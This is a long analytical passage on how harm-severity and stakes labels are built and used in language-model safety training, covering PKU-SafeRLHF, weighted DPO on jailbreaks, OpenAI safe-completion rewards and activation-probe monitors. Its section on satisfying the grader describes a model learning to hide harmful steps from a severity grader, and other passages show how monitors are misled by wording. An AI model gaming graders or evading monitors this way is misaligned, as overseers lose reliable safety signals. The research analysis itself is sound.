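The most useful test of these labels would compare them with physicians' ratings of the same cases. Mohamed, Emad and Hamdi (2025) ran a fairly similar test in *A Multi-Layered Large Language Model Framework for Disease Prediction*. They collected Arabic posts in which patients described their symptoms, with severity labels made under a medical adviser's supervision. Three fine-tuned classifiers matched those labels in 57% to 69% of cases, depending on the classifier and on how another model had prepared the text. AraBERT, the model behind the 52% classifier, matched them in 57% to 65%. Without fine-tuning, the three classifiers matched them in 39% to 49%.

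These figures don't show whether the errors understated or overstated the severity. They also don't show how often two physicians would have agreed, because there was only one set of labels. MedPRMBench gives a rough idea of physician agreement, though on whether a reasoning step was wrong rather than on severity. Physicians who independently reviewed the same 5,763 steps agreed 84.7% of the time. Their kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They may well agree less on how much harm an error would do, since textbooks don't answer that question.

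Larger models might do better than these classifiers. In the triage test from the first section, several general-purpose models were good at ranking emergencies above other cases. But those cases were carefully written, whereas MAQA questions are short, informal and sometimes in dialect.

Checking the Arabic labels would not take much work. Two physicians could grade 500 randomly chosen questions. If about 24% were critical, the sample would contain about 120 critical questions, enough to estimate the classifier's recall to within about 9 percentage points. Researchers could then use the same questions to test whether weighted training improves answers to critical questions. In their later paper, Alansary and colleagues list manually validated severity labels and tests of emergency answers as future work.

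## Harm severity in language-model safety training

The Arabic severity scores applied to patients' questions, but safety training for chatbots more often uses grades of the model's answers, based on how much harm could follow if someone acted on them. Early datasets recorded only whether an answer was harmful, so instructions for a nerve agent and a string of insults got the same label. Many researchers now use graded scales that resemble stakes labels, but in three well-documented systems, the grades used in training do little to separate the worst harms from ordinary rule-breaking. These scales deal with answers that break a safety policy, and the next section covers conversations where a lot is at risk but nobody intends harm.

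### Nineteen categories and three levels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) introduced one of the first large safety datasets with severity levels. It has 265,000 question-answer pairs based on about 44,600 questions. Language models wrote most of the questions, which the researchers requested in sets of three ranging from minor to severe harm. Annotators checked each pair against 19 categories of harm, including violence, cybercrime, privacy violation and animal abuse. Pairs that fell into none of the categories counted as safe, and the rest got one of three severity levels.

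| Level | Harm | Response it calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a small, local effect, with no law broken | Simple personal measures | Swearing at someone |
| Moderate | Serious damage to individuals, including death | Government or professional agencies | Street-level drug dealing |
| Severe | Mass casualties or comparable damage to groups | National or international resources | Releasing a virus that causes a pandemic |

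The severity levels draw partly on emergency management and mostly measure how large a response an event would need. This makes them awkward as stakes weights for a chatbot, because one person's death counts as only moderate. An answer that helped a man poison his boss would get the same level as a printed example from the dataset that explains how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. In the annotation guide, an answer that recommends beating a schoolmate with an iron rod until he gives in is labeled minor, although the definition reserves that level for acts that break no law.

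### Labels shared between people and GPT-4

Ji and colleagues found that annotators were still inconsistent after training, so they used GPT-4 to recommend labels for each question-answer pair and explain them. One of 28 annotators then chose the final labels with that advice on the screen.

GPT-4 also did the first check of the finished labels. It reviewed a 20% sample and sent a batch back if fewer than 80% of the sampled labels passed. A human team then checked 10% of each accepted batch, and the researchers checked another 5% to 10%.

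Agreement ranged from 82.3%, between GPT-4 and the annotators, to 88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers. These figures don't measure agreement on severity separately, and people may find severity harder to agree on than whether an answer is harmful at all. The judgements also weren't independent if the annotators had already seen GPT-4's advice. For example, if GPT-4 consistently underrated the severity of answers about suicide, annotators who followed its advice would agree with it, and those who corrected it often enough would have their batch returned.

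The researchers trained a classifier on the labels, and its results suggest that severity is harder to judge than harmfulness. The classifier separated harmful from harmless examples with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.94, but its precision for the severe level was 0.71 and its recall 0.64. If a designer used it as a label source and gave severe examples a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 1, the truly severe examples would have an average weight of about 6.8. For every 640 severe examples it flagged correctly, it would also flag about 260 that belonged at a lower level.

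### A cost model that sees only a sign

Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train that classifier, which can filter a chatbot's conversations. To train a chatbot, they used two other models. They trained a *reward model* on people's choices of the more helpful of two answers, and a *cost model* to estimate how harmful an answer was. They then trained the chatbot to get high reward while limiting the cost.

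The cost model's loss contains a number s for each answer, which is +1 if the answer is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. With C as the model's cost score and σ as the function that turns a score into a probability, each answer adds

−log σ(s × C)

The loss formula does not include the severity level. So if the cost model gives a harmful answer a score of −2, as though it were harmless, the loss is about 2.1 whether the answer is an insult or a plan to start an epidemic.

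Annotators also compared pairs of answers and marked which was more harmful, and the guide allowed them to use the severity levels to decide. In a later check, the cost model's scores agreed with people's graded safety ratings, which training had never used, so the model had learned something about degrees of harm from the comparisons. But training penalized mistaking a severe answer for a moderate one no more than any other mistake about which answer was worse.

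Separating harm from helpfulness seemed to help. Alpaca2, a fine-tuned model, gave a less harmful answer than its original version in 94.0% of comparisons when training used separate judgements, and in 88.6% when it used a single combined preference. These comparisons did not measure how much harm was left.

### What became of the dataset

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The most common version, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

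DPO has no separate cost model, so it depends heavily on how the preference data defines "better". Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, point out that the preferred answer in PKU-SafeRLHF is only the safer of the two. A language-model judge rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe. In one pair that Ji and colleagues print, both answers explain how to steal classified files from a government database, and both have the severe label. DPO would train a chatbot towards one of them. The original method avoids this because its cost model scores both as harmful.

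Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, and merged them with similar pairs from another dataset. This removes the confusion, but it also discards every comparison between a bad answer and a worse one, which is how the original dataset conveyed degrees of harm. Their training then orders the pairs by difficulty instead of severity, measuring difficulty by how close the untrained model's own answer is to the safe one. They report that this cut harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompts by 13.6 percentage points.

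*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model to rank answers by how badly they violate a given policy. The model ordered pairs more accurately than competing models, mainly because of added training examples that differed in severity. The researchers built most of the test pairs with the same procedure as the training pairs, and do not claim that this accuracy carries over to pairs built differently.

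### Harm scores that choose pairs and weight parts of them

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) used harm scores in training. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in about 15% of failures only the reasoning or only the answer was at fault. For example, a model might correctly explain why a request was dangerous and then fulfil it anyway. Ordinary DPO treats the whole output as one piece, so it cannot target the faulty part.

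The method starts with *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past safety training. The model writes five outputs for each prompt. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scores the harmfulness of each output's reasoning, its answer and the two combined, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two outputs become a training pair only if their combined scores differ by more than 0.5.

Let d₁ be the difference between the two outputs' reasoning scores and d₂ the difference between their answer scores. Training applies DPO to the reasoning and the answer separately and adds up the two losses with the weights

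d₁ / (d₁ + d₂) for the reasoning and d₂ / (d₁ + d₂) for the answer

Suppose the better output scores 0.2 lower on reasoning and 0.8 lower on the answer. The weights are then 0.2 and 0.8, so most of the correction goes to the answer. Gaps of 0.15 and 0.6 would give the same weights. Because the weights always add up to 1, they shift emphasis between the reasoning and the answer within a pair but never make one pair count more than another. Only the 0.5 cut-off makes some pairs count more than others, by leaving some out.

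GPT-4o's harm scores mostly measure how far the model complied, not how much was at stake. Under the scoring instructions, a clear refusal gets 0, and an answer that cooperates fully with a forbidden request and gives usable detail gets between 0.75 and 1. Thorough guides to shoplifting and to making a nerve agent could therefore both score close to 1.

When trained on the same pairs, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful content in response to 1.83% of attacks with ordinary DPO and 0.81% with the weighted version. About four-fifths of that improvement came from prompts written in codes and ciphers, where the rate fell from 4.32% to 0.11%. Results for ordinary DPO on these prompts varied widely from one cipher to another, so the gain is less general than the average suggests. The test also counts any harmful content as a failure, regardless of how severe the harm would be.

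Hu and colleagues checked their judge by rewording its instructions without changing their meaning. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 for answers, 0.67 for whole outputs and 0.58 for reasoning. The whole-output score decides which pairs enter training, so at a correlation of 0.67 a different wording would probably have selected a noticeably different set, although Hu and colleagues regard the judge's behaviour as consistent.

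*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes a later method that also sets separate targets for the reasoning and the answer. It ranks several outputs at once instead of two, and rates each output by the weaker of its reasoning and its answer.

### Safe completions

OpenAI put severity into the reward through *safe-completion* training, which judges the model's answer. Its earlier models had learned to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information. Under safe-completion training, a model may give general information on a risky subject as long as it leaves out detail that would make harm materially easier.

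The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a restricted one, and a refusal that offers something else. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

Here h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, which an answer can earn by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The safety score s comes from a reward model that compares the answer with OpenAI's written policy for that type of content. Full compliance gets 1, "severe or definitive" violations get 0, and borderline and low-severity violations fall in between. The reward model is given the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning.

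Because of the word "or", a minor but unmistakable violation gets 0, just as a catastrophic one does. Severity therefore affects the score only in cases near the edge of the policy.

Suppose a direct answer would have a helpfulness of 1 but has a chance q of being a clear violation, while a cautious alternative has a helpfulness of 0.6 and no chance of being a violation. The direct answer has an expected reward of 1 − q, so the alternative scores higher only if q is above 0.4. By the formula from the first section, that threshold corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.5. The ratio is the same whether the violation would be a shoplifting tip or a method for culturing a pathogen. The threshold would fall to 1% only if the alternative had a helpfulness of 0.99. OpenAI's products also use separate classifiers to catch dangerous requests, but the reward formula itself does not favor more caution as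 the possible harm grows.

### Comparison with refusal training

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways too. In the test, a reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

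In the controlled comparison, the new method was safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Across all malicious prompts, its safe answers were more than a point more helpful on a four-point scale, because a bare refusal scores 1. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

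The researchers had a reasoning model grade the remaining unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high severity, based on how serious and how likely the harm would be. The grader was not given OpenAI's policy. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers moderate or high. For GPT-5 Thinking, the share was 14.7%, including 3.7% rated high.

GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers to the biology prompts overall, so its serious failures fell by proportionally more than their share did. The overall drop matters because the share can also fall when training only adds minor failures. If a model gave 43 serious and 57 minor unsafe answers, for example, adding 190 minor ones would cut the serious share from 43% to about 15% without removing any serious ones. On the larger set of prompts, the shift towards milder failures also remained when the researchers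 counted all answers, not only the unsafe ones. It is less certain how much of the biology result comes from the reward, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in so many other ways. In the controlled comparison on biology, the two methods were equally safe, but the new one was more helpful and its failures were again milder.

Human reviewers without access to the policy broadly agreed with the graders. They judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training cut the share of answers they rated clearly unsafe by 33%. The share for GPT-5 Thinking was half the share for o3.

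### Later system cards

OpenAI has since extended the approach to the actions a model takes as well as what it writes, with stricter limits for users under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes these extensions. Its section on safe completions describes no change to how severity affects the reward in training.

The main measure there is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the policy allows both the response and the actions. In the card for the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a similar yes-or-no measure, counting the outputs that were not unsafe. Neither measure shows how harmful the remaining failures are, which the 2025 paper did report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does say that Astra improved in high-severity situations where the danger comes from the wider conversation rather than an explicit request.

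### Too high and too low

The damage from an error in a severity score depends on whether the score is too high or too low. Suppose again that a direct answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a safe alternative has 0.6. Under the reward formula, the model then learns to answer directly whenever the grader's safety score is above 0.6.

| Request | Correct safety score | Grader's score | Reward for answering | Reward for the alternative | What the model learns |
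|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | To avoid a useful safety question |
| A weapons procedure phrased as general background | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | To give the procedure |

In the first row, the grader overestimates the answer's harm. A user loses some useful advice, and if the grader makes the same mistake with every question that mentions toxic gas, the model becomes evasive about the whole subject. In the second row, the grader underestimates the harm, and training rewards the dangerous answer more than the safe one.

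Companies are more likely to notice needless refusals than rare, serious failures. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects are common, users complain when a model refuses them, and OpenAI routinely tests for such refusals. A test can miss a rare, serious failure because it may not include the type of request that causes it. If that type makes up one in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 9,000 has about a 40% chance of containing none.

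A severity weight is supposed to make up for the rarity of severe examples, so underrating their severity removes that protection. The definitions of the severity levels can cause this even when annotators apply them correctly. For example, if a designer gave PKU-SafeRLHF's severe level a weight of 10 and its moderate level a weight of 2, every answer that could help someone kill one person would get a weight of 2.

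Nobody appears to have tested by experiment what happens when severity labels are too high or too low, for instance by deliberately raising or lowering the labels in a safety dataset and then measuring needless refusals and serious failures. The mechanism is clear from the formulas, but the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

### Whose severity

Some errors in severity labels are disagreements between raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes an exchange in which a person suggests looking for the lynching tree and a chatbot cheerfully tells them to go ahead. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote by the White raters alone would have labeled it safe in the training data. These raters made a yes-or-no judgement, but people also disagree about how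 severe a harm is.

Much of the evidence on severity comes from ratings of AI-generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset in which people of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated how harmful they found each image on a five-point scale. These characteristics significantly influenced the ratings. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that the gaps between groups depended on the type of harm, and that a diverse pool of raters judged images quite differently from experts trained on a policy. The gaps also differed from those earlier studies found for text, so they don't reliably predict how the same groups would grade a chatbot's answers.

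In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a step up the rating scale means the same thing for every group of raters. If one group only scored higher than another, a designer could subtract the difference, but subtraction would not fix a difference in what the steps mean. The researchers reanalysed 0-to-4 ratings of AI-generated images and similar ratings of 107,620 online comments. For each group, they checked whether items with higher scores were more likely to be unsafe by an outside standard.

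The scores of Latinx and East Asian raters followed the judgments of policy-trained experts least closely. For East Asian raters, the share of images the experts called unsafe did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Both groups could still tell safe from unsafe images about as well as other raters. Replacing their scores with yes-or-no labels would therefore lose little information, while giving a 3 three times the weight of a 1 in training would partly amplify noise, at least by the experts' standard.

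The result changed when the other raters set the standard, with Black raters' scores following it least closely. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole may not perceive severity as historically marginalised groups do, and that the experts' guidelines covered those groups' concerns better. If so, a designer who discarded raters for not matching the crowd would lose people who had noticed something the crowd missed. The researchers warn against using their measures to exclude groups. They also warn that differences in how people use a scale can affect training and make a model refuse harmless requests, though they did not train a model to show this.

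These studies compare groups of raters rather than countries. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work on how people in different countries judge the severity of harmful online content, but no study appears to have compared countries' severity ratings of chatbot answers and then traced the effect through training.

Definitions of severity can reflect the political views of the country where they were written. PKU-SafeRLHF, made at Peking University, lists inciting and organising regional independence as an example of severe harm, alongside terrorist attacks on national leaders. It rates calling for the overthrow of a government without acting on it as moderate, the same level as an individual's death. Annotators in Scotland or Quebec might well not classify a campaign for independence as harmful. High agreement among annotators on one team would not reveal this difference, because they all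 work from the same definitions.

### Satisfying the grader

A model in training can influence its own severity label because the grader bases the label on the model's answer. The model might learn to drop alarming words, add a warning or present instructions as general background while leaving the harmful steps in place. This would improve its score without reducing the harm, which is a form of gaming even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

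No published experiment appears to have measured this for a severity grader. OpenAI's human evaluation is some evidence against it, since reviewers who had never seen the policy also found fewer clearly unsafe answers. But OpenAI chose them for their record on office-type tasks, not for expertise in weapons or biology, and a reader without that expertise may not notice that a vague-looking answer includes the one step that matters. In the study of biological risk, a language model graded the severity of the failures, and it could miss the same things as the reward model used in training. The same concern applies to the study by Hu and colleagues, who describe GPT-4o as their judge for safety evaluation and also used it to choose the training pairs.

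Models sometimes reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra calls this *metagaming* when it appears in the model's written reasoning, and *oversight gaming* when the model acts on it in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Both definitions cover any kind of grading, not just severity scores.

A direct test would compare answers that received the same severity score, some written before training and some after. Specialists would rate how much each answer could help someone do harm, without knowing which model wrote it. If the specialists rated the later answers as more dangerous, the model would have learned to look safer to the grader than it was.

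## Conversations labelled high-stakes by GPT-4o and detected by probes

A parent who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler isn't breaking any policy, so the severity scales in the previous section don't apply, even though a wrong answer could do serious harm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for conversations like this that needs little compute. The paper calls an interaction high-stakes if the text indicates that a language model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled both the training and test conversations.

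The researchers built the detector for monitoring, where it would pass suspicious conversations to a larger model or a person. They did not use it to weight training, but its score could serve as a stakes label, and the training weights worked out below extend their work to that use.

### A classifier that reads activations

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and updates that list layer by layer. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token. They left Llama itself unchanged.

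The simplest probe averages the activations over all tokens, multiplies each of the 8,192 averages by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The *attention probe* learns two sets of 8,192 numbers. One set gives each token a value, which is high if the token suggests high stakes, and the other determines how much each token counts in the average.

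Suppose one alarming word has a value of 4 and receives 60% of the attention, while the rest of the message has a value of −1. The total is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2, which converts to a score of 0.88. Without that word, the total would be −1 and the score 0.27.

The probes that used every token did best. Those that used only the last token or the highest-scoring one did worse, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

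A probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation of a comparable language-model monitor, but only if it scores conversations while Llama is answering users. To label an existing training set, a designer would have to run Llama over every example first. Asking Llama directly whether each conversation is high-stakes would take about as much computation, and this gave better results.

### GPT-4o as writer and judge

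GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kinds of people. For example, a situation in which a teacher and her students find that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea was paired with one in which the class is losing interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation. The two messages in a pair had the same language and tone and about the same length, so that a probe could not tell them apart by style. This produced about 8,000 messages in English, French, German and Hindi.

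Next, GPT-4o scored the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and rated its own confidence. The researchers labelled scores of 1 to 3 low-stakes and 8 to 10 high-stakes, and dropped messages with scores in between or low confidence. A classifier that only counted words could sort the training messages with 88.9% accuracy, so they also removed messages that relied heavily on telltale words such as "crisis" or "minor".

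The test conversations came from six existing datasets, which include medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. GPT-4o labelled them with the same instructions, which were to use its prior knowledge to judge whether the user's situation was high-stakes. The instructions did not define stakes.

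GPT-4o's label describes how serious a situation is, which can differ from how much harm an error would do. For example, a user might want the commas corrected in a report on a plane crash. The subject is grave, but a misplaced comma won't hurt anyone. To label the stakes of an answer, a designer would have to ask GPT-4o what could happen if the answer were wrong.

### How well the probe matched GPT-4o

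Across the six test sets, the attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out messages written by GPT-4o. The difference suggests that artificial conversations are easier to classify than real ones.

A yes-or-no label also needs a cut-off. When McKenzie and colleagues set it to mislabel 1% of low-stakes conversations as high-stakes, their best probe found 43% of the high-stakes conversations. Llama-3.3-70B with a prompt, the best of the prompted and fine-tuned language models, found 55%.

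A probe improves a lot when its training data includes a few examples from the setting where it will be used. In a shorter summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any prompted model's. GPT-4o labelled these examples too, so part of the gain may come from the probe learning how GPT-4o judges that kind of text.

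### The conversations in the middle

Dropping conversations scored from 4 to 7 gives a probe clean examples to learn from. It also removes the conversations that are hardest to label from the test sets, so probes score higher than they would on everything users write. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a similar effect with model judges. Five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The model judge matched people's ratings much better on turns where people agreed with each other.

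To see how much this could matter, suppose that a fifth of the high-stakes conversations and a fifth of the low-stakes ones are ambiguous. Let the probe rank 92% of pairs correctly when both conversations are clear, 75% when one is ambiguous and 55% when both are. The overall AUROC is then

0.64 × 0.92 + 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.55 ≈ 0.85

A designer who weights a training set has to weight the ambiguous conversations too, since leaving them out gives them a weight of zero, the same as the driving clips that nobody reviewed. Many ordinary medical and legal questions probably belong in this middle group. Whether a missed dose matters depends on the drug, which the user may not name.

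### When high stakes are rare

The researchers also balanced each test set, so that half of the conversations were high-stakes. This doesn't distort the AUROC or the 43%, but precision falls when high stakes are rarer, as it did for ChatGPT Health in the first section. If a share π of conversations is high-stakes, the recall is R and the false-positive rate is F, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

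The table applies this to 100,000 conversations, with R = 0.43 and F = 0.01.

| High-stakes share | High-stakes conversations | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test sets) | 50,000 | 21,500 | 500 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 430 | 990 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 43 | 999 | 4% |

Finding more of the high-stakes conversations hardly changes this. With prompted Llama's recall of 55%, precision would be 36% if 1 in 100 conversations were high-stakes and 5% if 1 in 1,000 were. At the same false-positive rate, even a detector that found every high-stakes conversation would have a precision of only 9% in the 1-in-1,000 case.

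Some of the most serious conversations are even rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the probe's precision would be about 2%. High-stakes conversations overall are more common because they include medical and financial questions, but a designer may care most about the rarest ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives in its own detection for this reason, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

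The false-positive rate may also be higher than 1% in practice. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) found that when jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state used cut-offs set on curated prompts, they often produced far more false alarms on messages from real users. If the false-positive rate here similarly rose to 4%, precision at a base rate of 1 in 100 would fall from 30% to about 10%.

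### Where the extra weight would go

Suppose a designer gives every flagged conversation a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 1. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is high-stakes, the probe flags 1,042 of 100,000 conversations, and each of those gets 9 extra units of weight. In total, about 390 extra units go to high-stakes conversations and about 8,990 to ordinary ones.

| High-stakes share | Share of total weight on high-stakes conversations, no weights | With the probe's labels | With perfect labels |
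|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.45% | 0.99% |

The weights still help, even though 96% of the extra weight goes to ordinary conversations when 1 in 1,000 conversations is high-stakes. High-stakes conversations get an average weight of 4.87 and ordinary ones 1.09. That ratio is about 4.5 however rare high-stakes conversations are, compared with the intended 10. Most of the shortfall comes from failing to detect high-stakes conversations, because false alarms alone would have reduced the ratio only to 9.2.

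A lower cut-off would catch more of the missed cases, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% could suit a first filter. But a lower cut-off would make the probe a worse source of weights. At a false-positive rate of 20%, ordinary conversations would have an average weight of 2.8. High-stakes conversations would then have at most 3.6 times the average weight of ordinary ones, even if the probe detected every high-stakes conversation.

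The lower cut-off makes more sense if a larger model or a person then checks what the probe flags. McKenzie and colleagues tested a version of this in which the larger model rechecked the conversations with probe scores closest to the median. That works on a balanced test set, where the median lies near the boundary between the two classes. When only 1 conversation in 100 is high-stakes, the median conversation is an ordinary one, so the rechecking would mostly be wasted. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this selection method for real use. A designer who expects few high-stakes conversations would recheck the highest scores instead.

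The probe's score is poorly calibrated for use as a weight without a cut-off. The scores were too low compared with GPT-4o's labels on most of the test sets, but would probably be far too high on real traffic. Suppose 70% of the test conversations with a score of 0.5 are high-stakes, which is odds of 7 to 3. If high-stakes conversations make up 1 in 100 of real traffic, instead of half as in the test data, those odds fall by a factor of 99, and only about 2.3% of conversations with that score are high-stakes.

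### Alarming words and light phrasing

The probe's mistakes also follow a pattern. McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult messages by hand to see what misled their probe. In one, a user had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether that was wrong. The probe rated the message high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

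The probe also scored some high-stakes conversations too low. Joking about a serious matter sometimes lowered the score, as did mild words such as "minor" in front of a real injury. In a dataset about software tools, the probe often missed cases where the stakes depended on context that the words barely conveyed. For example, giving out a share price looks routine, but it matters if a trading company's customers act on the answer.

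The probe clearly outperformed a classifier based on word counts, so it relies on more than keywords. But its mistakes are systematic, like those of the raters in the first section who underrated slang. If messages labelled high-stakes had a weight of 10, harmless messages with alarming words would count ten times as much as emergencies that people joke about.

On social media posts about mental health, the probe did worse than nearly all the language models and gave high scores to some very short remarks with no context. McKenzie and colleagues could not fully explain the result.

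Someone with harmful plans benefits if a monitor gives their conversation a low score. If a company later reused its monitor's scores as stakes labels, any conversation that had evaded the monitor would get too little weight in training.

### An inherited idea of stakes

Training rewards the probe for matching GPT-4o, including where GPT-4o is wrong. Suppose GPT-4o rates questions about eviction deadlines as low-stakes, although a tenant who gets a wrong answer could lose their home. A probe trained on these labels learns not to flag such questions. The test can't reveal the mistake because GPT-4o labelled the test too, just as tests based on nurses' records couldn't reveal the nurses' undertriage.

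The reported recall would then be too high. If GPT-4o labelled a fifth of truly high-stakes conversations as ordinary and the probe learned to do the same, the probe would find 43% of the remaining four-fifths, or about 34% of the total.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a related effect in tests where one model judges the answers of others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. The same effect may have lowered the scores of DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the stakes test, where they scored slightly below prompted Llama. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the models interpret "high-stakes" differently, and also say they spent less effort on the prompts for these two.

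They acknowledge that their probes may have learned only GPT-4o's interpretation of high stakes, but give two arguments for using its labels anyway. The first is that people mostly agree with the labels. The main contributors rated a small sample from each test set, with two reviewers per conversation, and converted their scores to high or low.

| Test conversations | Reviewer agreed with GPT-4o | Two reviewers agreed with each other |
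|---|---|---|
| Mental health posts | 92.3% | 84.6% |
| Medical reports | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| Attempts to get harmful answers, several languages | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| All six test sets | 86.7% | 77.6% |

These figures are more favourable to GPT-4o than they may look. When two reviewers disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must agree with GPT-4o. The overall figures therefore imply that both reviewers contradicted GPT-4o in only about 2% of conversations, and only one did in about 22%. If GPT-4o had often made mistakes that were obvious to people, both reviewers would have contradicted it more often.

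This check is limited because the reviewers were the researchers themselves, who had discussed the concept at length, and the sample came from test sets without the ambiguous cases. Doctors, lawyers or people from other countries might have disagreed with GPT-4o more often. Even a 2% error rate is large when high-stakes conversations are rare. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were truly high-stakes and GPT-4o wrongly labelled 2% of the others as high-stakes, there would be about 20 wrong labels for every truly high-stakes conversation.

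The researchers' second argument is that GPT-4o's labels are related to some dangerous behavior that others had identified independently. They compared the labels with several tests of when Llama deceives people. Deception rose with the labelled stakes in two kinds of test, showed no clear relationship in two others and fell in one. This is weak evidence that the labels measure stakes, because a model's tendency to deceive is different from how much harm an error would cause.

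### More judges

A designer could ask several models for labels and take a majority vote. This helps less than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, n judges with an average correlation ρ are worth

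n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that the judges share.

Replacing GPT-4o with another model could also change the direction of the errors, as it did when models graded pilots' readbacks. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models as annotators on six social science tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others applied them too often.

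Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to score the risk of nearly a million actions by AI agents on a similar scale, from 1 to 10. Claude used its general judgement instead of fixed criteria for each score. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons between actions and warns against reading much into any single number, which makes them unsuitable as multipliers, like GPT-5.2's severity scores for diseases. A manual check of a separate label, for human involvement, also found errors in one direction. Claude sometimes reported that a human was involved in an action when none was, but it was nearly always right when it reported no involvement.

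### Follow-up work in 2026

Researchers have since used the probe's design more than its labels. Because of the results described above, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of combining tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the work as evidence that probes can detect high-stakes interactions. No follow-up appears to have used the probe's scores as training weights or tested the probe against labels from independent experts.

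In January 2026, Wiryadi tested whether such probes still work in a language missing from their training data. He translated the test conversations into Indonesian and did not retrain the probes. The mean AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.897 to 0.887 for one on Gemma 3 12B. The gap between GPT-4o's artificial messages and natural conversations was much larger, 6% to 13%. But translation doesn't test every difference between countries, because an Indonesian user might write about a serious problem in a way that no translated English message does.

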